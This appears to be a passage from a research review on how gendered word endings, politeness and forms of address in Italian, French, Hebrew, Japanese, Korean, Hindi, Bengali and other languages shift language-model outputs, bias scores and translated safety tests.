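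In one pair of replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began both lists with computer engineering and with economics and management. It then listed medicine, communication science and biotechnology after the masculine prompt, and nursing, language mediation and psychology after the feminine prompt.

The team also tried two spellings that some Italians use to avoid choosing a gender, replacing the final vowel with either an asterisk or a schwa, as in *indecisə*. The baseline was a request with no gendered words about the student, *Devo scegliere un corso di laurea, ma non so da dove iniziare* ("I have to choose a degree course, but I don't know where to start"). They sent the prompts to eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten times each at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

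To score the answers, they assigned each course to one of 14 official Italian fields of study, seven of which count as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). A STEM course earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth:

STEM score = 5a₁ + 4a₂ + 3a₃ + 2a₄ + a₅,

where each a is 1 if the course in that position is a STEM course and 0 if it isn't. The score runs from 0 to 15. If biotechnology counts as biology, Claude's list for the masculine prompt scores 5 + 1 = 6 and its list for the feminine prompt scores 5. The gap is only one point, although three of the five courses differ. The official definition of STEM excludes medicine, so the change from medicine to nursing, perhaps the most stereotyped difference between the lists, has no effect on the score.

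The team compared groups of answers using Earth Mover's Distance. This is the least movement needed to turn one group's scores, on a scale from 0 to 15, into the other's, where movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of points they move. If half the answers had to move 2 points and the rest could stay where they were, the distance would be 1. Groups with identical scores have a distance of 0. The distance is the same whichever group scored higher, so finding out which one did requires looking at the scores.

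| Groups compared | Distance between STEM scores |
|---|---|
| Feminine and masculine | 1.20 |
| Feminine and neutral spelling | 0.88 |
| Feminine and unmarked | 0.86 |
| Masculine and unmarked | 0.36 |
| Masculine and neutral spelling | 0.33 |
| Neutral spelling and unmarked | 0.22 |

About 7% of the answers to the feminine prompts scored 0 or 1, while the lowest scores in the other three groups were typically around 4. Almost every model recommended industrial and information engineering less after feminine prompts, and all but GPT-3.5 tended to recommend political and social sciences more. The smaller distances are harder to interpret because two random samples of answers to the same prompt would rarely match exactly, and the published distances have no margins of error. A value of 0.2 or 0.3 may be noise.

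The masculine prompts produced answers closer to the unmarked baseline than the feminine prompts did. A translator who followed the masculine default would therefore have changed the STEM scores less than one who chose the feminine. This fits models' tendency to use masculine forms in their own writing. Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, had seven models write cover letters and counted the gendered word forms. Masculine forms were twice as common as feminine ones in French and eight times as common in Italian. Feminine forms appeared more in letters for work involving care, children or physical appearance, and masculine forms in letters for physical, technical and manual work. The study measured which gender models tend to write in, but not how they respond to a user's gender.

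Many earlier studies of bias signal gender with first names, so Benedetto and colleagues also added common Italian names such as Sofia and Leonardo. The distance between the female and male groups rose from 1.20 to 1.73, so the endings alone produced 69% of the distance found with names. On two other measures of the same lists, the shares were 61% and 76%. But three of the four templates with names also have a gendered noun or adjective, or both, so the comparison shows that a name adds fairly little once the endings are there, not how strong an effect names would have alone.

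### Asking for advice and playing a student

The figure of 1.20 combines three kinds of prompt. Some are in the first person ("I am a student"), some in the second ("You are a student") and some in the third ("My daughter has to choose"). Their results are very different:

| Distance between STEM scores | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine and masculine | 0.50 | 2.62 | 0.57 |
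| Feminine and unmarked | 0.33 | 2.36 | 0.29 |
| Masculine and unmarked | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The three distances between feminine and masculine prompts average 1.23, close to the combined figure. The second-person prompts account for about 70% of the sum of the three distances. A team that tested only ordinary first-person requests would have reported a distance of 0.50 and probably drawn a milder conclusion.

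Benedetto and colleagues suggest that safety training has reduced the bias in ordinary requests without removing the underlying associations, which then reappear in the second person. The difference could also arise because the task changes. The first-person prompts end with the question of which courses "I" should consider, and the second-person prompts with the question of which courses "you" are considering, so the model switches from advising a student to playing one. Italian women study engineering less often than men, so an accurate imitation of a female student would differ from one of a male student even if the model would give both the same advice. The study doesn't compare the answers with enrolment figures, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate the real difference.

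On either explanation, role prompts are the most vulnerable to a translator's choice of gender. Researchers often use prompts of the form "You are a …" to simulate patients, voters or survey respondents, and an English role such as "a student" or "a teacher" leaves the gender open. In Italian, even "You are an assistant" has to be *Sei un assistente* or *Sei un'assistente*, which differ only in an apostrophe. Benedetto and colleagues tested *studente* and *studentessa*, which are much easier to tell apart, but not the assistant sentence, where the cue is so small that it may have no effect.

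The third-person results are less reliable because of the noun *persona*. The unmarked third-person prompt begins *Una persona deve scegliere* ("A person has to choose"), and one of the three marked templates continues with *È indeciso* or *È indecisa*. After *persona*, the feminine adjective is ordinary agreement and doesn't show the person's gender, while the masculine one looks like a mistake. This may be why the masculine prompts were further from the baseline than the feminine ones in the third person only.

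### How far the Italian result reaches

The experiment covers one language and one task. Each gender had only three templates per grammatical person, so an oddity in one template could noticeably affect the results. The prompts also leave out the details that real students would mention. If a prompt says that a student loves chemistry, the ending of *indecisa* may have less effect on the model's answer, and Benedetto and colleagues plan to test this.

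The choice of models also limits the findings. The team left out reasoning models and the largest ones, and the newest it tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025. Smaller models generally showed larger differences than bigger ones from the same family, though GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini were an exception. Newer models weren't consistently better, so there is no clear trend from which to predict how current models would behave. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the different groups more similar answers than the two older Gemini models did, but Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the eleven, was among the least affected on one measure.

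A low temperature might have exaggerated the differences, as it does in translation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the distances between STEM scores by 26% on average, mainly because lists containing only STEM courses became more common in every group. On a measure that uses all 14 fields, the distances fell by less than 10%. Most of the effect therefore remains when the model's choices are more random.

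The newest models tested this way showed little or no effect, though on a different task. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studies how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to users who state something false. In some prompts a student wants study resources about the false statement, and in others a professor wants academic papers about it. Both prompts have masculine and feminine versions in Hindi, where verbs and possessives mark gender. In German, only the professor's prompt differs by gender, in the noun and its article. A language model labelled phrases in the replies that refuted the statement, objected to it indirectly, praised it or confirmed it. The results for the masculine and feminine versions were very similar or identical across models and types of phrase.

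This is compatible with the Italian study. A list of degree courses can follow the strong stereotypes about women and engineering, whereas a false statement about sunspots is equally false whoever repeats it. Counts of phrases could also miss other changes, such as a simpler explanation or different recommended reading. Newer models may also be less sensitive to gendered endings. Because the task and the models both changed, the two studies can't show which explanation is right. Running the degree-advice prompts on GPT-5.5 would help distinguish them.

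An English prompt without gendered words may still suggest the user's gender through its style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that English prompts in a style associated with women, with more hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"), received simpler and less formal answers than prompts in a style associated with men. Names at the end of the messages didn't explain the difference. If a translator adds or removes a hedge while changing the gendered endings, the resulting pair of prompts no longer isolates gender marking.

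### Asterisks, schwas and double forms

If a feminine ending changes the answers, one possible fix is a spelling that avoids gender. In the Italian study, this worked on the STEM score, where prompts with an asterisk or schwa were only 0.22 from the unmarked baseline, but it worked less well on another measure.

For that measure, Benedetto and colleagues turned each list into 14 numbers, one for each field, with 5 for a field in first place and 0 for a field not on the list. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of numbers along which the lists vary most. This main dimension captures almost 40% of the variation and depends most on engineering and on political and social sciences. The distances along it were as follows:

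| Distance on the main dimension | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and unmarked | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Neutral spelling and feminine | 0.22 | 1.67 | 0.30 |
| Neutral spelling and unmarked | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Neutral spelling and masculine | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

In the first and third person, the neutral spellings produced lists much closer to those for feminine prompts than to those for unmarked ones. A student who wrote *indecisə* got roughly the advice a woman would get, whereas avoiding gendered words led to roughly the advice a man would get. In the second person, the lists for neutral spellings fell between those for masculine and feminine prompts.

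One possible reason is that the model associates the spelling with a certain kind of writer. Italians who use a schwa may differ from other Italians in their politics or interests, and a model could have learned that from its training text. The study combines the asterisk and the schwa into one group, so it can't show whether the two spellings differ.

Neutral spellings can also cause model errors. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine open models complete sentences about people in hundreds of occupations, such as *la farmacista è considerata* ("the female pharmacist is considered"). Each Italian job title had a masculine form, a feminine form and a neutral form written with an asterisk. Two annotators checked 4,500 completions in Italian and English. In Italian, 36.6% of the completions changed the gender of the person in the prompt, usually to masculine,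 compared with 0.33% in English. All of the Italian errors followed feminine or neutral prompts, which made up two thirds of the sample, so the models got the gender wrong in about 55% of those cases.

Neutral prompts probably account for much of this, because Italian offers few ways to continue a sentence about a person without choosing a gender. But even if the models got every neutral case wrong, that would account for only 33.3 of the 36.6 points, so at least about a tenth of the feminine completions must also have changed gender.

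The models sometimes treated the subject as an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole instead of a person. This happened in 8% of the Italian completions after masculine job titles, 28% after feminine ones and 27% after those with an asterisk. Casula and colleagues note that Italian uses some of the same suffixes for female workers and for tools, such as *-trice* in *direttrice* ("female director") and *lavatrice* ("washing machine"). A feminine prompt can therefore get a different answer because the model misread the job title, and a bias score would not show whether the difference came from this or from a stereotype about women.

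French has other inclusive forms. In *L'écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, Ducel, Sato and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to name five famous people in each of 49 roles, such as writers or singers. In the prompts, "writers" appeared as the masculine *auteurs*, the feminine *autrices*, the double form *autrices et auteurs* in either order, or a contraction with a raised dot, *auteur·rices*. A sixth form added an *x* for non-binary people. The models produced 44,100 texts, and a program looked up the gender of each person they named. The table gives the percentage of men for the first five forms.

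| Model | Masculine | Feminine | Double form, feminine first | Double form, masculine first | Raised dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 | 13 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90 | 36 | 63 | 72 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 18 | 49 | 65 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 18 | 59 | 69 | 19 |
| CroissantLLM | 85 | 11 | 51 | 69 | 79 |

*Autrices* means women writers, so any man listed in response to the feminine form is a mistake, and the low figures for that form aren't evidence of bias. The masculine and double forms make a fairer comparison, since both can refer to writers of any gender. The masculine produced 86% men on average, and the double forms 56% or 68%, depending on the order. Most famous people in many of these roles may well be men, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the forms. The models therefore seem to treat the masculine largely as a word for men.

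The raised dot had the least predictable effect. It affected Mistral almost exactly as the feminine form did, and CroissantLLM much as the masculine did. Ducel, Sato and colleagues suspect that the models differ because they split words into tokens differently. CroissantLLM divides *auteur·rices* into *auteur*, the dot and *rices*, which keeps the masculine word whole, while Mistral breaks *auteur* into *aut* and *eur*. This explanation is untested, but the same "neutral" spelling produced 19% men from one model and 79% from another, so using it throughout a test doesn't give every model the same implied persona.

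*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar but weaker benefit in German. Inclusive forms made one German model more likely to continue with feminine or neutral words for the people mentioned, but masculine words remained much more likely.

### Pictures of *une sentinelle*

In the experiments so far, the ending usually indicated the person's gender. *Indecisa* suggests a woman, so a model that responds to it is using real information, even if it is irrelevant to the task. But the French word *sentinelle* ("guard") is grammatically feminine even when the guard is a man, so its gender shouldn't affect how a model imagines the person.

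In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested image generators with nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, using 40 nouns each from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The French *sentinelle* ("sentry") is feminine but suggests a man, and the German *Wildfang* ("tomboy") is masculine but suggests a girl. They put each noun into four prompts for a picture of one person, and translated the prompts into English and Chinese, where nouns have no grammatical gender. DALL·E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1 each produced four images for every prompt in each language, for a total of 28,800 images. Three other models labelled the person in each image as male, female or neither, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed.

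The table shows the percentage of men, averaged across the five languages and three generators and leaving out images labelled "neither".

| Nouns | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Prompt in the gendered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, with a female stereotype | 23 | 32 | 74 |
| Feminine, with a male stereotype | 65 | 80 | 62 |

Masculine nouns raised the share of men by 51 percentage points compared with English, and the difference was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of language and generator. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 points on average, with significant differences in 7 of the 15. The paper's abstract gives a larger feminine effect, 38% women compared with 28% in English, but its detailed results average to 38% and 35%. With DALL·E 3, feminine nouns often lowered the share of women. In German, for example, they produced women 25% of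 the time, compared with 53% for the English translations.

Saeed and colleagues attribute the weak feminine effect partly to developers' efforts to reduce bias in English. Many of the feminine nouns are occupations, and those efforts may already have led to more pictures of women for the English terms. Chinese has received less of this attention, and the feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 points compared with Chinese, which supports this explanation. The Chinese results also make it unlikely that the masculine nouns produced so many men simply because the prompts weren't in English.

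But these comparisons are between translations rather than minimal pairs, so the meaning can change along with the gender. The French noun *un commérage*, for example, means a piece of gossip, while the English "gossip" can also mean a person who gossips, stereotypically a woman. A generator may therefore be less likely to draw a woman for the French word, whatever its gender. The French prompts also end with a phrase meaning "represented by a human", in which *un humain* is masculine even when the noun is feminine. This could make all the French images more likely to show men, increasing the masculine effect and hiding part of the feminine one. The true effect of grammatical gender may be well below 51 points, but it would take many mistranslations to produce the whole difference, which appeared in every language and generator.

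Like Gnadt and colleagues' German experiment, this result is evidence that rewording a prompt with a noun like *persona* may not remove gender from it.

### Women, men and Hebrew verbs

People also respond to gendered wording that has nothing to do with the task. Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2021), in *The effect of language on performance*, gave 963 Israeli adults an online test of six mathematics questions from old university entrance exams. They randomly assigned each participant to instructions with the verb "answer" in the masculine or feminine singular. Because Hebrew defaults to the masculine, women often see both forms, but men rarely see the feminine.

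The main results come from the 759 participants born in Israel. Women scored an average of 54.5% when the instructions used the masculine and 59.5% when they used the feminine. Men scored 70.1% with the masculine and 64.0% with the feminine. The difference for women narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the difference for men met it (p = 0.032). The stronger evidence is that the effects ran in opposite directions and differed significantly, by about 12 points. The gap between men and women was about 15 points with masculine instructions, and would have been about 10 if everyone had been addressed in their own gender.

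Women also spent over a minute longer on the test when the instructions used the feminine, which suggests that they tried harder. Kricheli-Katz and Regev propose that the masculine makes women feel that the test is meant for someone else and reminds them of the stereotype that men are better at mathematics. To check the stereotype explanation, they gave another group a reading test about empathy, where the stereotype favours women. The effect reversed, with women scoring 56.6% with the masculine and 51.0% with the feminine (p = 0.042). In a third experiment, a word-listing task with no obvious stereotype, women again did better with the feminine, though this result also fell just short of significance. Several of these p-values are close to 0.05, so the pattern needs replication before anyone relies on its details.

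In both the Hebrew and Italian experiments, a change of verb or adjective form that should have been irrelevant affected the results, and the effect depended on the task. But the explanation proposed for the Hebrew results doesn't apply to a model. The Hebrew participants were women and men, so the instructions could match or contradict their own gender, and they could lose confidence or give up early. A model has no gender for the wording to contradict, and its changed list of courses can come from associations between words in its training text. The Hebrew results therefore give no reason to expect a model to do worse at mathematics when a prompt addresses it in the masculine, or better when it uses the feminine.

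The 2021 results matter directly when researchers compare a model with people. Suppose a team translates a mathematics test into Hebrew, addresses everyone in the masculine and recruits equal numbers of women and men to set a human baseline. If those results hold, the women would score about 5 points lower than with feminine instructions, which would lower the baseline by about 2.5 points. The model would then look slightly better relative to people, even if the wording didn't affect its answers.

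## Experiments that change politeness or the form of address

The Italian experiment could isolate gender because *indeciso* and *indecisa* differ only in their endings. Experiments on how users speak to a model usually change more, varying up to three things together: the form of address, politeness (from "please" and "could you" to insults) and formality of vocabulary ("get" or "obtain"). If all three change and a bias score moves, a translator choosing only between *tu* and *vous* learns little about the effect of that choice.

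### What the grammar lets an experimenter change

German keeps address and politeness apart:

| "Answer the question" | Familiar | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *Beantworte die Frage.* | *Beantworten Sie die Frage.* |
| With "please" | *Beantworte bitte die Frage.* | *Beantworten Sie bitte die Frage.* |
| With an insult | *Beantworte die Frage, du Idiot.* | *Beantworten Sie die Frage, Sie Idiot.* |

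Sentences in the same row differ only in address, and those in the same column differ only in politeness. Address is almost as easy to vary in Spanish. *¿Cuándo naciste?* and *¿Cuándo nació usted?*, a pair from *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models*, both mean "When were you born?" The familiar version doesn't need a pronoun, but the formal one needs *usted* because *¿Cuándo nació?* can also mean "When was he born?"

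Translation systems can change vocabulary along with the form of address. When Garcia and Firat got Google Translate to switch from familiar to formal Spanish, it changed the pronoun and replaced *sacaste* ("you took out") with a form of the more formal verb *obtener* ("obtain"). Two versions of a test made this way would differ in vocabulary as well as address.

Politeness is harder to vary separately from speech level in Japanese and Korean requests, because the verb has to show a speech level. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used several Japanese forms of "tell me", including the deferential *oshiete itadakemasen ka*, the polite *oshiete kudasai*, the casual *oshiete* and the blunt *oshiero*. Removing *kudasai*, the usual equivalent of "please", also makes the request casual.

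None of these forms is as neutral as "tell me" is in English. *Oshiete* suits a friend. Japanese exams often use another command form, as in *kotaeyo* ("answer"), which is normal in writing but would sound like an order in conversation. Even if a researcher numbers the English and Japanese prompts from 1 to 8, level 4 may not imply the same relationship in both languages.

### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

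Yin and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness for each task in English, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers ranked them to check the order. The English prompts at level 8 begin "Could you please", while those at level 1 include the insult "scum bag" and a threat. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, plus one model suited to each: Llama-2-70B-chat for English, ChatGLM3-6B for Chinese and Swallow-70B for Japanese. These models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

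The models summarised 500 news articles per language and answered more than 5,000 exam questions. Abusive prompts had the clearest effect on exam scores. From politeness level 2 to the abusive level 1, Llama's English score fell from 51.3% to 28.4% and GPT-3.5's from 57.1% to 51.9%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 76.5%. Llama sometimes refused to answer threatening prompts. Its base version, which lacks the chat training, dropped only from 54.1% to 51.2%, so the chat training probably caused most of Llama's fall. Ordinary politeness mattered less and had no consistent effect across models and languages.

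For the bias test, the models labelled sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in words for a group, such as "old" and "young". The English pairs were from CrowS-Pairs, and the team used similar collections for Chinese and Japanese. The score, called the bias index, is

BI = 100 × (pairs whose two sentences get different labels) / (all pairs).

This index is a rough measure of bias for three reasons. First, it ignores direction, so a model gets the same score whether it rates the sentence about young people lower or the one about old people. Second, it rises with random error. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would give different labels to two thirds of the pairs and score about 67. The base version of Llama scored between 52 and 76 in English, which could be mostly noise. Third, the index treats a refusal as a fourth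 label, so a model looks unbiased if it refuses both sentences but biased if it refuses only one. GPT-3.5 often refused both sentences when the English prompt was abusive, which lowered its score.

The Chinese prompts come closest to testing the form of address, because Chinese has a familiar "you", *ni*, and a formal one, *nin*. Levels 1 to 3 use *ni*, always with orders or threats. Levels 4 and 5 have no pronoun, and levels 6 to 8 use *nin*, always with "please". No two prompts differ only in the pronoun, but two comparisons help to separate address from politeness.

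Levels 5 and 6 both include "please". Level 6 adds *nin* and softens "don't output anything else" to "no need to output anything else". Levels 1 and 2 both use *ni*, but level 1 is more abusive and adds a death threat. The table shows how much the bias index rose or fell, averaged over the four Chinese categories (age, gender, appearance and sexual orientation).

| Model | Adding *nin* (level 5 to 6) | Adding abuse (level 2 to 1) |
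|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.1 | +22.2 |
| GPT-4 | −0.4 | +14.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | +0.4 | +22.1 |

Abuse raised the index in all 12 combinations of model and category, although the pronoun stayed the same. Adding *nin* raised it in seven combinations and lowered it in five, never by more than 5.5 points. Each category has only about 200 pairs, so chance could produce changes of that size. The comparison therefore gives no sign that formal address has a large effect. But adding *nin* where there was no pronoun may not have the same effect as replacing *ni* with *nin*, and an index that ignores direction could miss a shift from one stereotype to its opposite.

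In Japanese, the step from level 5 to level 4 removes *kudasai* and the polite ending *desu*, so it changes politeness as well as speech level. The gender index again moved in different directions across models, rising by 3.5 points for GPT-3.5 and falling by 2.7 for GPT-4 and 6.5 for Swallow.

Most users don't threaten their assistants, so the middle of the scale matters more for ordinary tests. Ordinary prompts also change over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found fewer markers of politeness in the later ones. Because the prompts were all in English, we can't tell from them whether French users moved from *vous* to *tu* over the same period.

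### Korean requests and Japanese titles

In 2024, researchers in Seoul tested five Korean ways of asking a model to choose the right answer to an exam question. They intended these to run from least to most polite: a direct command, a command with the softener *jom*, a question asking whether the model wouldn't choose the answer, a question asking whether it could, and a statement that it would be nice if it did. All five have familiar verb endings, so the experiment changed politeness while leaving the form of address almost constant.

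GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59.3% with the plainest request to 55.8% with the most polite, while CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, improved from 41.6% to 46.9%. The test had only 113 questions, so these are differences of four and six answers, too few to support a general rule. Politeness affected the form of the replies much more. CLOVA X explained its answer 20% of the time after the plainest request and 63% after the most polite.

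Sato (2024), in *The Honorific Effect*, did nearly the reverse, changing how the user addressed the model but not the request. Every prompt was a request to explain the conservation of momentum and ended in the same polite verb form. The user either didn't name the model, used its name alone, or added one of 12 titles or spellings of titles to the name. These ranged from *-chan*, for children and close friends, to *oshishō-sama*, for a revered master. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered each version 50 times.

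Averaged over the models, answers were 3.7% shorter with *-chan* than with no name, and 4.9% longer with *hakase* ("doctor", for someone with a doctorate). Answers to the most reverent title were 1.3% shorter, so length didn't increase steadily as titles became more respectful. Nearly all the answers used polite Japanese whatever the title.

Sato also counted physics terms. Coral, a model from Cohere, mentioned quantum mechanics in 62% of answers after *oshishō-sama* and 42% with no name. The title may have caused this difference, or it may be chance, since some large differences would appear by chance among the study's more than 600 such comparisons (13 forms, eight groups of terms and six models). GPT-3.5 confused momentum with energy most often after the familiar *-kun*, used for boys and young men, and the respectful *sensei* ("teacher"), ten times each, so the errors don't follow the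 level of respect either.

The two experiments suggest that phrasing and titles can change the length and content of an answer. Neither measured bias, so they don't show whether these changes would make a model stereotype people more or less.

### The missing pronoun swap

A search of preprints found no bias test that swaps only the familiar and formal pronouns and their verb forms. Satheesh and colleagues came close by writing matched *Sie* and *du* instructions for their German BBQ, but they published no results for either.

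*PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) adapts the bias test BBQ for Pakistan in English and Urdu, with 214 templates. In its "language formality" category, eleven new templates cover formality in Urdu, which the team defines broadly to include pronouns, honorifics and the choice between Persian-Arabic and everyday Hindustani vocabulary. Formality is the subject of these items, but the way the user addresses the model doesn't change, because the Urdu instruction always uses the formal *āp*. A score for the category therefore can't show how *āp* affects a model's answers, or separate the effect of pronouns from that of vocabulary.

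English can't express the distinctions in these templates, so the English half of the test presents them in Urdu written in Latin letters. For this category, the "English" and Urdu versions therefore differ only in script. The six models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did poorly in both scripts, even when the context gave the answer. They may have misunderstood the items, so their bias scores are hard to interpret.

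Across the whole test, answers went against the stereotype more often in Urdu than in English. Hashmat and colleagues suggest that honorifics and politeness markers may affect how models process Urdu questions. But the language, the machine translation and the form of address all changed together, so we can't tell from this result whether *āp* contributed to the difference.

The evidence on choosing between *tu* and *vous* is indirect. Severe abuse can change a bias index by 20 points or more with no change of pronoun, and formal address in Chinese showed no consistent effect in three old models. These results don't show that the choice is harmless. A shift of two or three points could matter when a team is comparing languages with close scores, and Yin and colleagues' experiment was too small and its index too crude to reliably detect a shift that small.

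### Who receives an honorific

Models also choose forms of address and reference when they write. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" can be the respectful *ve chikitsak hain* or the plain *vah chikitsak hai*. A model that uses the respectful form for men and the plain form for equally distinguished women treats them unequally, but an English test can't detect this bias because both forms have the same English translation.

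Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, studied such forms in more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4o labelled the pronouns and verbs, agreeing with human checkers on about 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one. Overall, 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones used honorific forms. The paper gives ratios by gender, which correspond to these percentages:

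| Articles with honorific forms | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| About men | 82% | 88% |
| About women | 68% | 85% |

The gap is 14 percentage points in Hindi but only about 3 in Bengali, which is small enough for labelling errors to matter. To control for other differences between people, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an honorific while holding the others constant. The features included fame, age, historical era and whether the person came from the same culture as the language. In Hindi, the odds were still about 2.2 times as high for men as for women. The model didn't include profession, so part of the remaining gap could reflect different treatment of, say, politicians and actors.

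Fame mattered more. With the other features held constant, the odds of an honorific were nearly five times as high for famous people as for infamous ones, such as R. E. Dyer, the British officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. This held in both Hindi and Bengali, though the infamous group is small, with 83 Hindi articles and 130 Bengali ones. Withholding an honorific is an accepted way to express disapproval, so it would be odd to call this difference a bias, but the gender gap is harder to justify that way.

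The team then had six models write paragraphs about people with given characteristics. When the prompt included a name, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Krutrim-2 used honorifics more for women after adjustment for the other features, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 used them more for men, so the models didn't simply reproduce Wikipedia's gender gap. The split was the same in Hindi and Bengali, but three of the models used honorifics in at least 97% of their Bengali texts, leaving few exceptions from which to estimate a gap. Fame had a more uniform effect. In Hindi, all six models used honorifics more for famous people than for infamous ones, though the difference was very small for Qwen. All but Llama did the same in Bengali.

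In another task, the models wrote the paragraph in English and then translated it. The table shows the percentage of texts with honorific forms when the prompt included a name.

| Model | Hindi, direct | Hindi, via English | Bengali, direct | Bengali, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
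| Mistral 7B | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

Going through English reduced the use of honorifics in ten of the 12 comparisons, often by a third or more. As with gender, the model has to choose the form again, and it chooses the plain form more often. A test writer who translates English items about doctors or neighbours into Bengali could easily refer to these people less respectfully than a Bengali author would.

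No single rate is correct, because the native speakers whom Mukherjee and colleagues consulted sometimes preferred different forms for the same person. The study also covers only the people a text talks about. A chatbot that speaks casually to some users and formally to others would be a more direct sign of unequal treatment.

Such a test would have to allow for models using speech levels inconsistently. Jeong and colleagues told 11 models which of three Korean speech levels to use, and the models often mixed up the two polite ones, *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*. If a model answers one woman in *haeyo* and one man in *hapsyo*, the difference may be an accident, and only a pattern over many replies would be evidence of bias.

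## Translated safety tests and what they record

In a safety test, researchers send a model harmful requests, which it should decline, and often some that only sound harmful, which it should answer. Annotators or a second model then label the replies. The score can be the refusal rate or the share of replies rated harmful. To compare languages, researchers translate the requests into each one and measure how much the scores differ.

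The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything in Arabic would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful ones. Translated safety tests still share a problem with translated bias tests, because the wording of a request can depend on the speaker's gender and on how the speaker addresses the listener.

### What a request reveals about the person asking

Suppose an English test contains the request "I bought a shirt and the security tag is still on it. Could you help me take it off?" In Russian, "I bought" is *kupil* if the speaker is a man and *kupila* if the speaker is a woman. "Could you" is *mog by ty* to a man, *mogla by ty* to a woman and *mogli by vy* in formal address, where the verb is plural and doesn't show gender. The request therefore has six Russian variants.

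To decide whether to help, a model has to guess whether this person paid for the shirt. It might guess differently for a man and a woman, or for someone who uses formal address and someone who uses familiar address. Style affects refusals in general, and in the politeness experiments Llama 2 sometimes refused ordinary exam questions because the prompt contained a threat. That doesn't establish whether a verb ending or a pronoun is enough to affect refusals. In the Italian degree-advice experiment, gendered endings changed the advice, but the request was harmless and gave the models no reason to refuse.

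Many requests don't involve these choices. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes a French item that also asks about a shirt's security tag. It begins *Comment puis-je retirer* ("How can I remove"), which fits a speaker of any gender and contains no "you".

### Four tests and their rules for translators

Vij and colleagues describe a joint exercise by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes translated English prompts into nine languages, using both human and machine translation, and had native speakers check the results. The translators had five written rules. They were to leave ciphers, computer code, proper names and numerals unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless an official translation existed. No rule mentions the user's gender or the form of address.

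The printed examples show that translators made these choices anyway. One French item addresses the model formally, with *votre tâche* ("your task") and *pouvez-vous* ("can you"). A Telugu item also uses the polite "you". A Japanese item, by contrast, uses the pronoun *anata* and the plain ending *da* to tell a bank's chatbot what it is, which is far from how a customer would speak to a bank. Only the Farsi team comments on its choice. It translated into formal Farsi and warns that people may write to chatbots in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

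For the RefusEU test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) had two language models write harmful questions separately in each of 12 European languages. They used DeepL to translate only the models' instructions and the lists of crimes and writing styles, all from Polish. The instructions specify a crime, a style and a language, but no gender or form of address.

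The translated questions vary in grammatical gender and form of address. Among the samples that Krasnodębska and colleagues print, the Polish question addresses the model as a woman (*mogłabyś*, "could you") and the Czech one addresses it as a man (*bys mohl*). The Slovenian question uses a masculine verb, *izpolnil*, whose subject the English translation renders as "I". The French sample uses *vous*, and the Spanish one uses familiar forms. A researcher reviewed 100 examples per language but read them in English machine translation, which removes all these differences.

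The review also shows that style varied across languages. The question matched the requested writing style in 61 of 100 Polish examples and 88 of 100 Latvian ones.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 45,000 items in 12 languages, including texts originally written in each language, translations and local adaptations. Its rules come closest to covering gender. Replacement names must keep the gender, age and social status that the original name implies, and an item about gender bias must keep its target. The quality check also lists "register" (level of formality) as a possible error. But the rules don't cover what to do when English leaves the speaker's gender open, or which form of address to use.

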